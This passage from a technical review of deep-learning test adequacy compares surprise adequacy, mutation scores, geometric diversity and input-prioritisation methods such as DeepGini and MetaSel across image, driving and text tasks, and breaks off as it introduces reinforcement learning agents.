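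The way faults were counted also raises the actual detection rates. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assigned each error on the test data to the nearest cluster from the training data, and counted only the clusters that received at least one error. If the training data gave 100 clusters and the test errors fell into 60 of them, a subset that found 30 would have a detection rate of 50 percent, not 30. The full test set always scores 100 percent, even if it misses some kinds of failure. A new kind of failure would also end up in an existing cluster. TEASMA can therefore estimate how much of the variety of failures found by the original test set a smaller set retains, but not whether the original test set has gaps.

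Running TEASMA with the mutation score took about five times as long as with DSC and eight times as long as with IDC. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend the mutation score for critical uses such as driving and healthcare, and IDC where speed matters more. They skipped IDC's filter for out-of-distribution inputs because all their images came from the original datasets. That filter took up nearly all the running time in Dola and colleagues' experiments, so IDC may lose most of its speed advantage for testers who need the filter.

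### How unrealistic mutants can predict failures

Unrealistic mutants are good enough to predict detection rates if mutation scores change with them in a regular way, because the fitted curve can correct for differences between the two. On seven of the eight pairs, for example, the mutation score rose quickly at first while the detection rate lagged, which means the first mutants were easier to kill than failures were to find.

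Mutation scores and fault detection are also plausibly connected, because slight damage to a network mostly changes its answers on inputs near a class boundary, where the undamaged network probably makes many of its own errors. A test set with borderline images from many classes will then tend to kill many mutant-class pairs and contain many kinds of failure. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried individual mutation operators and smaller groups of them, but none had a significantly higher correlation with the detection rate than all the operators together, so the exact type of damage may not matter much for this purpose.

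These results are compatible with the small overlap Ahmed and colleagues found between DeepMutation++ mutants and real faults, because TEASMA only predicts how many kinds of error a test set will reveal in a network as it stands.

### Set size as a confounder

A simpler explanation for the high correlations is that the subsets varied in size. A larger test set fills more surprise intervals, kills more mutants and includes inputs from more failure clusters. This is partly by design, because Kim and colleagues require that adding tests never lowers an adequacy score. Adding tests never lowers the detection rate either, so the two measures would rise together as test sets grew even if they had no other connection.

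A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 500 surprise intervals and each catches 0.2 percent of inputs, while each failure cluster catches 0.1 percent. Suppose also that an input's surprise score has nothing to do with whether the network gets it wrong. If an interval or cluster catches a share p of inputs, the chance that a random test set of m inputs includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. This gives:

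| Inputs in the test set | Expected surprise coverage | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 300 | 45% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Across test sets of these sizes, the rank correlation between surprise coverage and the number of faults found would be close to 1, even though surprise coverage would not help a tester choose between two sets of the same size.

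Size could also account for the different curves. If each interval (or mutant-class pair) catches a share p of inputs and each cluster a share q, then removing m from the two formulas gives approximately:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − score)^(q/p)

When q equals p, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a detection rate of 0.8. When q is 0.14 times p, the same score corresponds to a rate of 0.2. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found these two rates for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The formula is only a rough guide because real intervals and clusters vary in size. Still, it shows that such curves can arise without any link between surprise and failure.

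This is an inference about the results of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who did not test how well the number of inputs alone would predict the detection rate. The three mutation scores fit this inference well. The mutant-class score keeps growing as the test set gets larger, and its correlation was at least 0.98. The any-input score grows until a fairly small set has killed every mutant, and its correlation was between 0.45 and 0.92. The average killing score stays in the same range for subsets of different sizes, as they point out, and its correlation was below 0.1. However, the average also ignores whether different inputs kill different mutants, which might help explain its low correlation.

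The errors on the test data suggest that the mutation score measures something besides the size of a test set. IDC doesn't use the network, so its score for random subsets of similar data should depend almost entirely on the number of inputs. Its average error of 0.18 is therefore a rough estimate of the error from using size alone, and the mutation score's error was half as large.

The difference probably comes from switching from training data to test data. The ResNet20 network was wrong on about 3 percent of its training images and 11 percent of its test images, so a test subset contains more failures than a training subset of the same size. IDC cannot detect this change, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note, but the mutation score can rise if the harder images are also more likely to kill mutants. This is an advantage of the mutation score, but it doesn't show that the score predicts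 which of two equally large test sets from the same source finds more failures.

Researchers have found the same problem in ordinary software. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) cites earlier work by Inozemtseva and colleagues, who compared test suites of equal size and found that code coverage correlated only weakly or moderately with mutation scores, depending on the formula. The 2026 study repeated the comparison with tests written by language models and also found weak correlations for individual suites of equal size. The correlations were much stronger, reaching 0.78 in one case, when it compared each model's average results.

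### Results at a fixed size

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, recognized early on that coverage can rise because a test set is larger. (This is an earlier title of the study that found surprise coverage more promising than neuron coverage.) They compared adding adversarial images with adding the same number of ordinary ones, which the first coverage experiments had not done. Their initial 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 percent, while adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it slightly more, to 64.50 percent.

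The main experiment used nine pairs of dataset and network and test sets of exactly 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, with 500 sets for each setting. It compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. When the sets mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, LSC's correlation with this error rate was at least 0.4 for about half of the pairs. With ordinary inputs only, the correlations for sets of 1,000 ranged from −0.21 to 0.12 for LSC and from −0.05 to 0.15 for DSC.

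Chen and colleagues say the correlations are weak because ordinary errors are often rare, so the test sets differ little in how many they contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were just as weak for two ImageNet networks that misclassified about a third of the images.

Even the favourable results depended on the upper bound of the surprise scale. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest score among the test inputs, then reduced it to exclude the top tenth of scores. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign attack, this changed LSC's correlation with the share of adversarial images from 0.71 to −0.86. The reduced upper bound probably excluded many of the adversarial images, so sets with more of them had fewer scores left to fill the intervals.

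Chen and colleagues counted errors, many of which may have the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted failure clusters instead. Each of their 30 settings, which combined six pairs of dataset and network with five sizes, used 60 random test sets of equal size. LSC had a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in 3 of the 30, and DSC in none. (The count for DSC may be one too low. The 2021 version prints one of its correlations as 0.30 with a p-value of 0.33, but with 60 test sets a correlation of 0.30 would have a p-value of about 0.02.)

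These results differ from TEASMA's even though four of the six pairs combine the same datasets and network designs, and both studies build clusters in the same way. Surprise coverage had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the detection rate when the size of the test sets varied, but the correlation mostly disappeared when the size was fixed. Whether size varied is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the studies also differ in other ways, such as whether they sampled training or test data for these correlations.

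The results at a fixed size also have limits. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to count as significant, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues could easily have missed weaker ones. Random test sets of equal size are also much alike, and a measure that can't rank them might still detect a large gap, such as a missing class. Ma and colleagues covered this kind of case in their first experiments with mutants, where they compared balanced test sets with equally large sets drawn mostly from one class, but they did not count failure clusters.

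### Geometric diversity

One measure did keep its correlation at a fixed size. Geometric diversity, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues adapted from other areas of machine learning, describes how different the images in a set are from each other. It uses the features that VGG-16 extracts, so it needs neither labels nor the network under test. With one row of features per image in a matrix V:

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

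This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. If two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), their rows span a square with an area of 1, and the diversity is 1. If the second image instead has the features (0.8, 0.6), it is more like the first, so the area falls to 0.6 and the diversity to 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0. Real feature sets give values too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the determinant's logarithm.

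A single duplicate image makes the score zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero if there are more images than features, which means large test sets need a VGG-16 layer with more features.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked that geometric diversity responds to variety. For sets of 100 images, it rose steadily as they increased the number of classes from one to ten. They then found a significant positive correlation between geometric diversity and the number of failure clusters in all 30 settings. A simpler measure based on the standard deviation of each feature showed such a correlation in only 10. Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to calculate than LSC and DSC.

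The correlations were modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 and averaging 0.31 in the 20 settings for which the 2021 version gives clearly legible results. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the test sets' ranks, so the more diverse of two test sets would often find fewer clusters. The correlations are also surprisingly similar across settings. With 60 test sets per setting, chance alone should give them a standard deviation of about 0.12, but it was only about 0.04. An independent repeat with more test sets would be useful.

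Geometric diversity may also have had an unfair advantage over surprise coverage, because both it and the failure clusters use VGG-16's features. A set of images that is spread out in those features tends to cover more groups defined by them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked a related concern, that general variety explained the result, by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. If it did, test sets that covered more of these clusters should also have covered more failure clusters. They found no significant positive correlation in eight settings, with values from −0.27 to 0.17.

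This is reassuring but doesn't fully answer the concern, because the number of clusters touched is a cruder measure than geometric diversity. Building the failure clusters with a different feature extractor would test more directly whether the correlation still holds.

Diversity and coverage seem to measure different things. Of 175 correlations between geometric diversity and the coverage criteria, only 13 were significant and positive. Kim and colleagues likewise object to evaluations based on the assumption that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage.

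### Putting the measures in one tool

Comparing surprise coverage, IDC and mutation scores on test sets of the same size would show how much each helps predict faults beyond what the number of inputs already predicts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew 300 subsets at each size, so anyone with their results for individual subsets could calculate the correlations within each size without creating new mutants or clusters.

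ADEPT, a tool from Kao and colleagues, would make it easier to repeat the comparison on other networks. It calculates neuron coverage and its refinements, LSA, DSA, IDC, coverage of the network's decision boundaries, and mutation scores for pre-training and post-training mutants. It also stores activation traces and mutants for reuse, which would save a lot of time when scoring thousands of subsets of the same data.

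Kao and colleagues describe ADEPT but don't compare its measures. ADEPT's mutation score is the share of mutants killed, whereas TEASMA's best results came from the mutant-class score, so researchers who want to repeat the TEASMA study would have to add that score. They could use ADEPT's template for new measures to add it, along with geometric diversity and the number of inputs as baselines.

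## Choosing which inputs to label first

A company can often collect far more new inputs for a network than it can afford to label. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. In test prioritisation, the tester runs the network on all the unlabelled inputs and ranks them by how likely the network is to be wrong. People then label them from the top until the budget runs out.

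Ranking inputs for labeling is a different task from judging a test set. A ranking succeeds if mispredictions come early, even if they are all alike, whereas an adequacy measure should also reward variety. The top of a ranking is also a poor sample for estimating accuracy. If 80 of the first 100 inputs are errors, accuracy on that sample is 20 percent, even if the network is right on 95 percent of all inputs.

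Surprise adequacy gives each input its own score, so testers can use it directly for ranking. Its main rivals are much simpler.

### DeepGini

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. DeepGini uses only these probabilities:

DeepGini = 1 − (sum of the squared output probabilities)

For the output (0.9, 0.1), the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. For (0.5, 0.5), it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50, so the input that produced (0.5, 0.5) is labeled first. The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to the output probabilities differ. It is highest when all classes are equally likely.

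Other scores use the same probabilities in slightly different ways. One is 1 minus the highest probability, and another is 1 minus the gap between the top two:

| Output | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | 1 − gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

DeepGini ranks the third output first, while the gap score puts the second output first. With only two classes, the three scores always give the same order. None of them can detect a confident error. For example, an output of (0.99, 0.01) has a DeepGini score of 0.02 whether the network is right or wrong.

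Feng and colleagues measured success by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), where each misprediction counts as a fault. With n inputs, k of them mispredicted:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the mispredicted inputs) / (k × n) + 1/(2n)

If a ranking of ten inputs has its two errors in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. The best possible ranking would score 0.90, and a random one would average 0.50. Feng and colleagues rescaled the result so that a perfect ranking scores 1.

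On the MNIST test images, DeepGini scored 0.984, while the two forms of surprise coverage, LSC and DSC, each scored 0.658. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, and DSC took almost 20 minutes.

Some of the weaker results look unreliable, however. One neuron coverage criterion reached its maximum after 86 of the 10,000 images, so the order of the rest should have been arbitrary. Yet its score was 0.023, which means nearly all the errors came last. The program probably left tied inputs in some fixed order that happened to be related to the errors. This could also have affected the surprise coverage results, since those rankings ran out of new intervals to fill early too.

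### The replication

Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with their own code on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a set of film reviews that a network classifies as positive or negative. They trained 100 networks for each dataset and compared 39 ranking methods: DeepGini, 24 based on neuron coverage, 10 based on surprise and four other measures of the network's uncertainty.

They also replaced the adversarial inputs in the original study with realistic corruptions, such as blurred images and mistyped words. An adversarial attack usually stops once a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the others, which leaves two classes with similar probabilities. DeepGini detects this pattern, so adversarial inputs had given it an unfair advantage.

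The table gives APFD in percent, first for the ordinary test set and then for a set that also includes corrupted inputs. The times are for ranking an MNIST test set:

| Ranking by | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
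| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 | 1,060 s |
| MDSA | 89.9 / 68.6 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 65.8 / 64.1 | 60 s |
| LSA | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 | 152 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 | 37 s |

DeepGini beat every surprise and neuron coverage method on all eight test sets, and its overall lead was statistically significant. But it was no better than 1 minus the model's highest class probability, which is about the simplest score possible. DSA was the best surprise score on every test set, and LSA was no better than a random order on CIFAR-10.

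APFD scores for different datasets are not directly comparable, because the best possible score falls as the error rate rises. Under the plain formula, a perfect ranking scores 1 minus half the error rate. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong on about 31 percent of the test images, so DeepGini's score of 70.9 percent was out of a maximum of about 85 percent.

### Surprise scores and surprise coverage as rankings

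The surprise figures in the table come from ranking inputs by raw surprise score, highest first. Feng and colleagues had instead tested surprise coverage, which orders inputs by whether they fill a new interval of the surprise scale.

Suppose four inputs have surprise scores of 1.9, 1.85, 0.9 and 0.1, and each interval is 0.2 wide. Ranking by score puts them in that order. Ranking by coverage puts one of the first two last because they share an interval, even though it is much more surprising than the inputs at 0.9 and 0.1.

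Coverage also stops being informative quite early. With 1,000 intervals and a test set of 10,000, at least 9,000 inputs have no meaningful order.

On the ordinary MNIST test set, ranking inputs by surprise coverage gave an APFD of roughly 65 percent, while ranking them by raw surprise scores gave 92.5 percent for DSA and 87.5 percent for LSA. The gap may be smaller on the other datasets, since Weiss and Tonella elsewhere call the coverage rankings only mildly inferior. They conclude overall that the raw scores often do better. Surprise coverage's poor results as a ranking are therefore not good evidence against surprise scores, or against using coverage to measure the variety of a whole set.

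Surprise did better for choosing inputs for retraining. Weiss and Tonella retrained networks on inputs chosen by each method and compared them with networks retrained on randomly chosen inputs, a baseline missing from Kim and colleagues' 2018 experiment. When both the selected inputs and the evaluation data included corrupted examples, DSA improved accuracy over random choice by 0.38 to 1.41 percentage points, and DeepGini improved it by 0.37 to 1.30 points. The differences between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores were not statistically significant. Since all these gains are small, the choice of method matters less for retraining than for finding errors.

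### Ranking inputs with mutants

Mutation testing can also provide a ranking. PRIMA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that the network is more likely to be wrong on an input if small changes alter its prediction. *MetaSel* describes how it works:

1. Make mutants of the network, and make altered copies of each input.
2. Compare the network's original prediction with the mutants' predictions and with its own predictions on the altered copies.
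3. Summarise the differences, including changes in the output probabilities, as a list of features for each input.
4. Train a ranking model on inputs with known labels, then use it to rank the unlabelled ones.

The ranking model is useful because a simple count of changed predictions can mislead. In the two-neuron example of post-training mutants, the borderline input (3, 1) changes class in all five mutants, the clearest input (5, 0) in four, and (1, 3) in two. Ranking by this count correctly puts the borderline input first but puts the clearest one second, because the cruder mutants change the class of even easy inputs. A trained model can learn to give such mutants less weight.

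PRIMA is now mainly of historical interest. *MetaSel* cites a later comparison by Hu and colleagues in which PRIMA took 50 times as long as DSA on CIFAR-100, and DeepGini consistently found errors more effectively. *MetaSel* leaves PRIMA out of its experiments for these reasons. Mutation scores may still be useful as adequacy measures, since a group of mutants can help compare whole test sets even if ranking single inputs with them is slow.

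### Surprise scores on fine-tuned networks

Companies often fine-tune an existing network, training it further on a small set of new examples to adapt it to new conditions. MetaSel ranks inputs for fine-tuned networks. It trains a small additional network to predict errors from the outputs of both the original and the fine-tuned network, on the reasoning that errors are more likely where the two disagree.

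Its evaluation covered 68 fine-tuned image classifiers. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with seven types of corruption at three levels of severity. The ten rival methods included LSA, DSA, MDSA and DeepGini. The measure of success was test relative coverage:

test relative coverage = (mispredictions found) / (the smaller of the labelling budget and the total number of mispredictions)

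If a test set has 20 mispredictions and the tester labels ten inputs, finding eight mispredictions gives a score of 0.8. The measure suits small budgets because a perfect selection always scores 1, even when the budget is too small to find every misprediction.

*MetaSel* names the best of the ten rivals in 92 combinations of network and budget, with budgets from 1 to 10 percent of the test set. None of the three surprise scores was the best in any of them. DeepGini was the best in only three, so its advantage over surprise does not make it the strongest method available. The most frequent winners among the rivals were:

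- Meta-model (43 combinations), which trains five more copies of the network and uses their disagreements to predict errors.
- DATIS (27), which checks whether the labels of the most similar training inputs support the network's prediction.
- Nearest neighbour smoothing (15), which averages the network's output probabilities for an input with those for similar test inputs.

Like DSA, DATIS uses distances between a new input and the training data. But DATIS compares the support for the predicted class with the support for the strongest alternative, both measured from the new input, whereas DSA leaves out the new input's distance to the other class. The success of DATIS suggests that the training data contain useful information about errors and that DSA uses it poorly.

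The surprise scores might have done better with other settings. The experiments used the deepest layer, which is often not the best one for detecting adversarial images. DSA was still the best of the three.

Speed is now a weaker objection to ranking inputs by surprise, at least with MDSA. Ranking the MNIST images took 1.08 seconds with MDSA, 1.16 with DeepGini, 5.40 with LSA and 165 with DSA. On CIFAR-100, with a much deeper network, MDSA took 48 seconds, DeepGini 27, LSA 63 and DSA 228.

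MetaSel equalled or beat the best alternative in all 92 combinations. On average, it closed 28 to 33 percent of the gap between the best alternative's score and a perfect score, depending on the budget. If the best alternative scored 0.70, closing 30 percent of the gap would give MetaSel a score of 0.79. However, MetaSel needs the original network and labelled data from before the fine-tuning, which a tester may not have.

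### The neural collapse study

A newer comparison, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to DSA. It covers 13 rankings, including a random one, on 14 pairs of dataset and network, ten for images and four for text. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in training, when a network's internal values for each class gather tightly around a central point and these centres spread out evenly.

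Their own method, NCIP, uses copies of the network saved at different points in training. It gives an input a high score if the predictions vary a lot across 30 of these copies and the final network's top two probabilities are close.

They plotted the number of errors found against the number of inputs labelled, and divided the area under this curve by the area for a perfect ranking. They did this for the whole ranking and for its first 500 inputs. The table averages their results on ordinary data over the 14 pairs:

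| Ranking by | Whole ranking | First 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| LSA | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| DSA | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| DeepGini | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| NCIP | 0.91 | 0.70 |

DSA beat DeepGini on six of the 14 pairs over the whole ranking, but DeepGini was ahead on all 14 in the first 500 inputs, though by less than 0.005 on a few of them. The first 500 matter more to a tester who can label only a small number of inputs, so DeepGini remains the better choice, especially as it is much faster.

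On CIFAR-10, DSA trailed DeepGini by almost ten points in Weiss and Tonella's study, but by no more than 0.002 over the whole ranking for either network in this study. Differences between the networks may explain this. Weiss and Tonella's were about 69 percent accurate, while the two in this study were 96 and 89 percent accurate. When neural collapse is strong, a network in effect chooses the class with the nearest centre. Distances between activation traces would then contain much the same information as output probabilities, so DSA and DeepGini would rank inputs similarly. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation for DSA.

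On test sets that included adversarial images, DSA and DeepGini were again almost equal, averaging 0.963 and 0.964 for the first 500 inputs. A random order scored 0.795, so these sets must have contained too many errors to test any ranking well.

NCIP performed best, but it works only if the developers saved copies of the network during training, which rules out most networks obtained from other companies. It is also slower, taking 374 seconds to rank inputs for the largest network, plus 148 seconds to choose which copies to use, compared with 19 seconds for scores like DeepGini.

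*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compared another new method with 22 others in 18 settings. It also found that ranking inputs by surprise was better than ranking them by coverage, but still relatively limited.

### Many errors from one cluster

Even a perfect ranking can produce a poor test set. Suppose a network has classified eight unlabelled digits, and the tester can afford to label four:

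| Image | Network's answer | Top two probabilities | DeepGini | Failure cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred 4 | 9 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50 | A |
| Blurred 4 | 9 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.49 | A |
| Blurred 4 | 9 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.48 | A |
| Blurred 4 | 9 | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.45 | A |
| Slanted 7 | 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.32 | B |
| Thick 3 | 8 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.18 | C |
| Clear 0 | 0 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.06 | none |
| Clear 6 | 6 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.02 | none |

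DeepGini ranks all six errors above both correct answers, so no ranking could have a higher APFD. Its first four inputs are all errors, so the test relative coverage is 1. But they all come from cluster A, which makes the fault detection rate only 1/3. Labelling one blurred 4, the 7, the 3 and the clear 0 would find three errors instead of four but cover every cluster.

This can happen because similar images tend to produce similar output probabilities and therefore similar ranks. Surprise scores have the same weakness, since similar images also tend to produce similar activation traces. A ranking that scores each input separately cannot account for whether the tester has already labelled similar inputs.

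Some methods try to choose varied inputs as well as likely errors. Adaptive Test Selection repeatedly picks the input most different from those already chosen. According to *MetaSel*, Hu and colleagues found that the method took 80 times as long as DSA on CIFAR-100 and was consistently less effective than DeepGini at finding errors. SETS looks for a varied selection among the most uncertain inputs. In Liu and colleagues' study, it averaged 0.52 for the first 500 inputs, compared with DeepGini's 0.65. Some loss is expected because a varied set passes over errors that resemble ones it already contains, so these figures don't show whether the variety was worth the loss.

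Liu and colleagues also counted the kinds of error each method found, defining a kind as a pair of true class and predicted class. On CIFAR-100 with one of the two networks, the tester labelled 500 test images, or 5 percent. NCIP found 374 kinds of error, and DeepGini found 360, the most of any rival method. At least 360 of DeepGini's 500 images were therefore errors, and at most 140 could have repeated a kind already found, so no group of similar errors like the blurred 4s dominated the top of its ranking.

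Repetition is probably a bigger problem in datasets with fewer classes. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 possible pairs of true class and wrongly predicted class, while a ten-class dataset has only 90. Counting pairs can also overstate how varied the errors are, because a single cause such as blur can produce several pairs.

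## Applying the measures beyond image classifiers

Most experiments so far have used networks that assign each input to a single class. Other networks predict a number, label every pixel of an image, pick a phrase from a text or choose a long series of actions. Surprise-based and mutation-based measures both need changes before they work on these networks.

DSA is the hardest to transfer because it relies on classes, and a network that predicts a steering angle has none. Kim and colleagues point out that, without class boundaries, an input far from one training trace isn't necessarily surprising, because it may still lie in a region with many others. LSA and MDSA do not need classes, so they transfer more easily. Kim and colleagues computed both for steering networks, but checked only by eye that images with higher scores were harder to recognise.

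Mutation testing needs a new definition of a wrong answer when a network predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the original network predicts a steering angle of 10.0 degrees and a mutant predicts 10.1. If any change in the prediction killed a mutant, almost every input would kill this one. The tester therefore has to choose an error threshold, such as 2 degrees, and the score depends on that choice. Statistical killing needs no threshold when it is based on average errors over a test set, but estimating the probability that a single input kills a mutant still requires one.

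A network can also produce many outputs for one input. It may outline the road in an image correctly but miss half of a car, and a single score for the image would hide the difference.

### Road images at Hyundai

Kim and colleagues dealt with this problem in their 2020 study with Hyundai. The network performed semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as "lane" or "vehicle" to every pixel. Labels for this task are expensive because people have to colour in each object. Kim and colleagues estimated that labelling one second of driving video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars at Google's public prices.

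They calculated surprise separately for each class of object:

1. The network classifies a grid of 64 by 42 points and enlarges the result to 512 by 336 pixels. Enlarge its internal values in the same way, so that every pixel has its own activation trace.
2. Sample 100 pixels of each class from each of 10,000 training images, then keep 10,000 of the resulting traces per class.
3. Fit LSA or MDSA to the traces of each class.
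4. In a new image, sample 1,000 pixels from each class the network predicts, score them against the training traces for that class, and average the scores.

An image with a road and two cars thus gets one score for "road" and one for "vehicle", and nobody has to label it first. Kim and colleagues compared these scores with the network's accuracy, measured by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the number that either region contains. The rank correlations should be negative, because higher surprise should go with lower accuracy:

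| Class | Test images | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void (areas outside the road) | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

Kim and colleagues had expected a weak result for the void class, since it mixes unrelated things. MDSA ranked the images almost exactly as LSA did, with correlations above 0.98, and processed 54,980 pixels per second compared with 249 for LSA. The most surprising images tended to have complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road. These rankings could help a company decide what to film next.

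These are some of the best results for surprise adequacy on natural data, but the study did not compare it with the network's own uncertainty, which is available for every pixel with very little computation. DeepGini and similar uncertainty scores usually beat surprise at finding image classifiers' errors, so they might do so here too.

To estimate the savings, Kim and colleagues simulated a team that labels only the more surprising images and treats the network's output on the rest as correct. When the team skipped up to half of the images, fewer than 5 percent of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. When it skipped 40 percent, the average IoU for vehicles in the skipped images was almost 0.9, so counting those images as perfect would raise the reported average by about 0.04.

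An IoU threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000 pixels as "vehicle", 700 of them correctly, the IoU is 700/1,300, or 0.54, so the image passes even though the network missed 30 percent of the car. The error rose with each stricter threshold that Kim and colleagues tried, so their conclusion that a team can save 30 to 50 percent of the labelling cost with negligible error depends on how precise the segmentation has to be. The fair baseline for the 5 percent figure is skipping images at random, which would miss failures at the rate found in the whole test set. That rate seems to be below about 20 percent, judging by the scale of their plot.

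They also added vehicle images to a training set of 16,750 and retrained the network. The IoU for vehicle bodies was 0.3831 before the addition, and afterwards it was:

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.4329 | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | 0.4397 | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | 0.4417 |

Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few. But each figure comes from a single training run. Doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered the IoU by 0.0076, about as much as their advantage over random images in the first row, so the differences between columns could easily be due to chance.

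### Text and traces in several clusters

Surprise scores need activation traces of a fixed length, but a network produces more internal values for longer texts. Kim and Yoo (2020), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, used BiDAF, a network that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, and 10,570 test questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The layer they chose produces one vector for each word in the paragraph, so they averaged these vectors to get an activation trace of fixed length.

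LSA was higher on average for questions the network got wrong (−152.8) than for those it got right (−158.4). The difference was highly statistically significant because there were so many questions, but it was small compared with the standard deviation of about 24 in each group. These figures imply that a random wrong answer would have a higher LSA than a random right answer only about 57 percent of the time.

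The most extreme scores were more useful. Among the 100 questions with the highest MDSA, the network got 27 percent exactly right, compared with 44.6 percent for random questions. For LSA, the figures were 31 and 45.4 percent. Kim and Yoo also computed LSA from each quarter of the layer separately and concluded that every version could find difficult questions. That conclusion is too strong, because one quarter gave 44 percent, almost the same as random selection.

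The network may be part of the problem. BiDAF got only 52 percent of its own training questions exactly right, so even if a question was similar to the training data, BiDAF could not necessarily answer it. Kim and Yoo also make this point.

Another possible cause is the shape of the data. Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, plotted activation traces and found that those of an image classifier formed one cluster per class, while those of a network that finds names in text formed several. ("Multimodal" here means having several peaks, not combining text with images.) They changed two of the scores to allow for this:

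- MMDSA divides the training traces into clusters and computes MDSA against the nearest one.
- MLSA describes the training traces as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre and spread, and takes the negative logarithm of the height at the new trace.

For example, if half of the traces lie near 0 and half near 10, MDSA gives an input at 5 a lower surprise score than one at 10. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, MMDSA correctly ranks the input at 5 as more surprising, with a score of 5 against 0. Kim and Yoo chose the number of clusters that gave the highest average of (b − a) / max(a, b) across traces, where a is a trace's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.

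They tested nine networks on three tasks, with a different kind of trace for each:

| Task | Activation trace | Original scores | Cluster-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | One per text | Worked on film reviews and news topics | Not needed |
| Finding names | One per name | Sometimes failed or ranked names in reverse | Often better |
| Answering questions | First and last words of the answer, joined | Often poor | Some improvement |

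For text classification, the entropy of the output probabilities also worked well, so a tester may not need surprise scores there. The original scores did worse on a five-level sentiment task where the network was only about 45 percent accurate, which again suggests that they work only when the network fits its training data reasonably well. DSA was reliable for names, probably because it uses the nearest training trace and so doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster. DSA could not be used for question answering, which has no fixed classes.

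Kim and Yoo present these comparisons as plots without summary numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the clusters helped. They say question answering is still a challenge.

### Reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. A test is a starting situation, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole the agent must balance on it, and the result is the total reward or whether the agent succeeded. Testers usually have no fixed test set.

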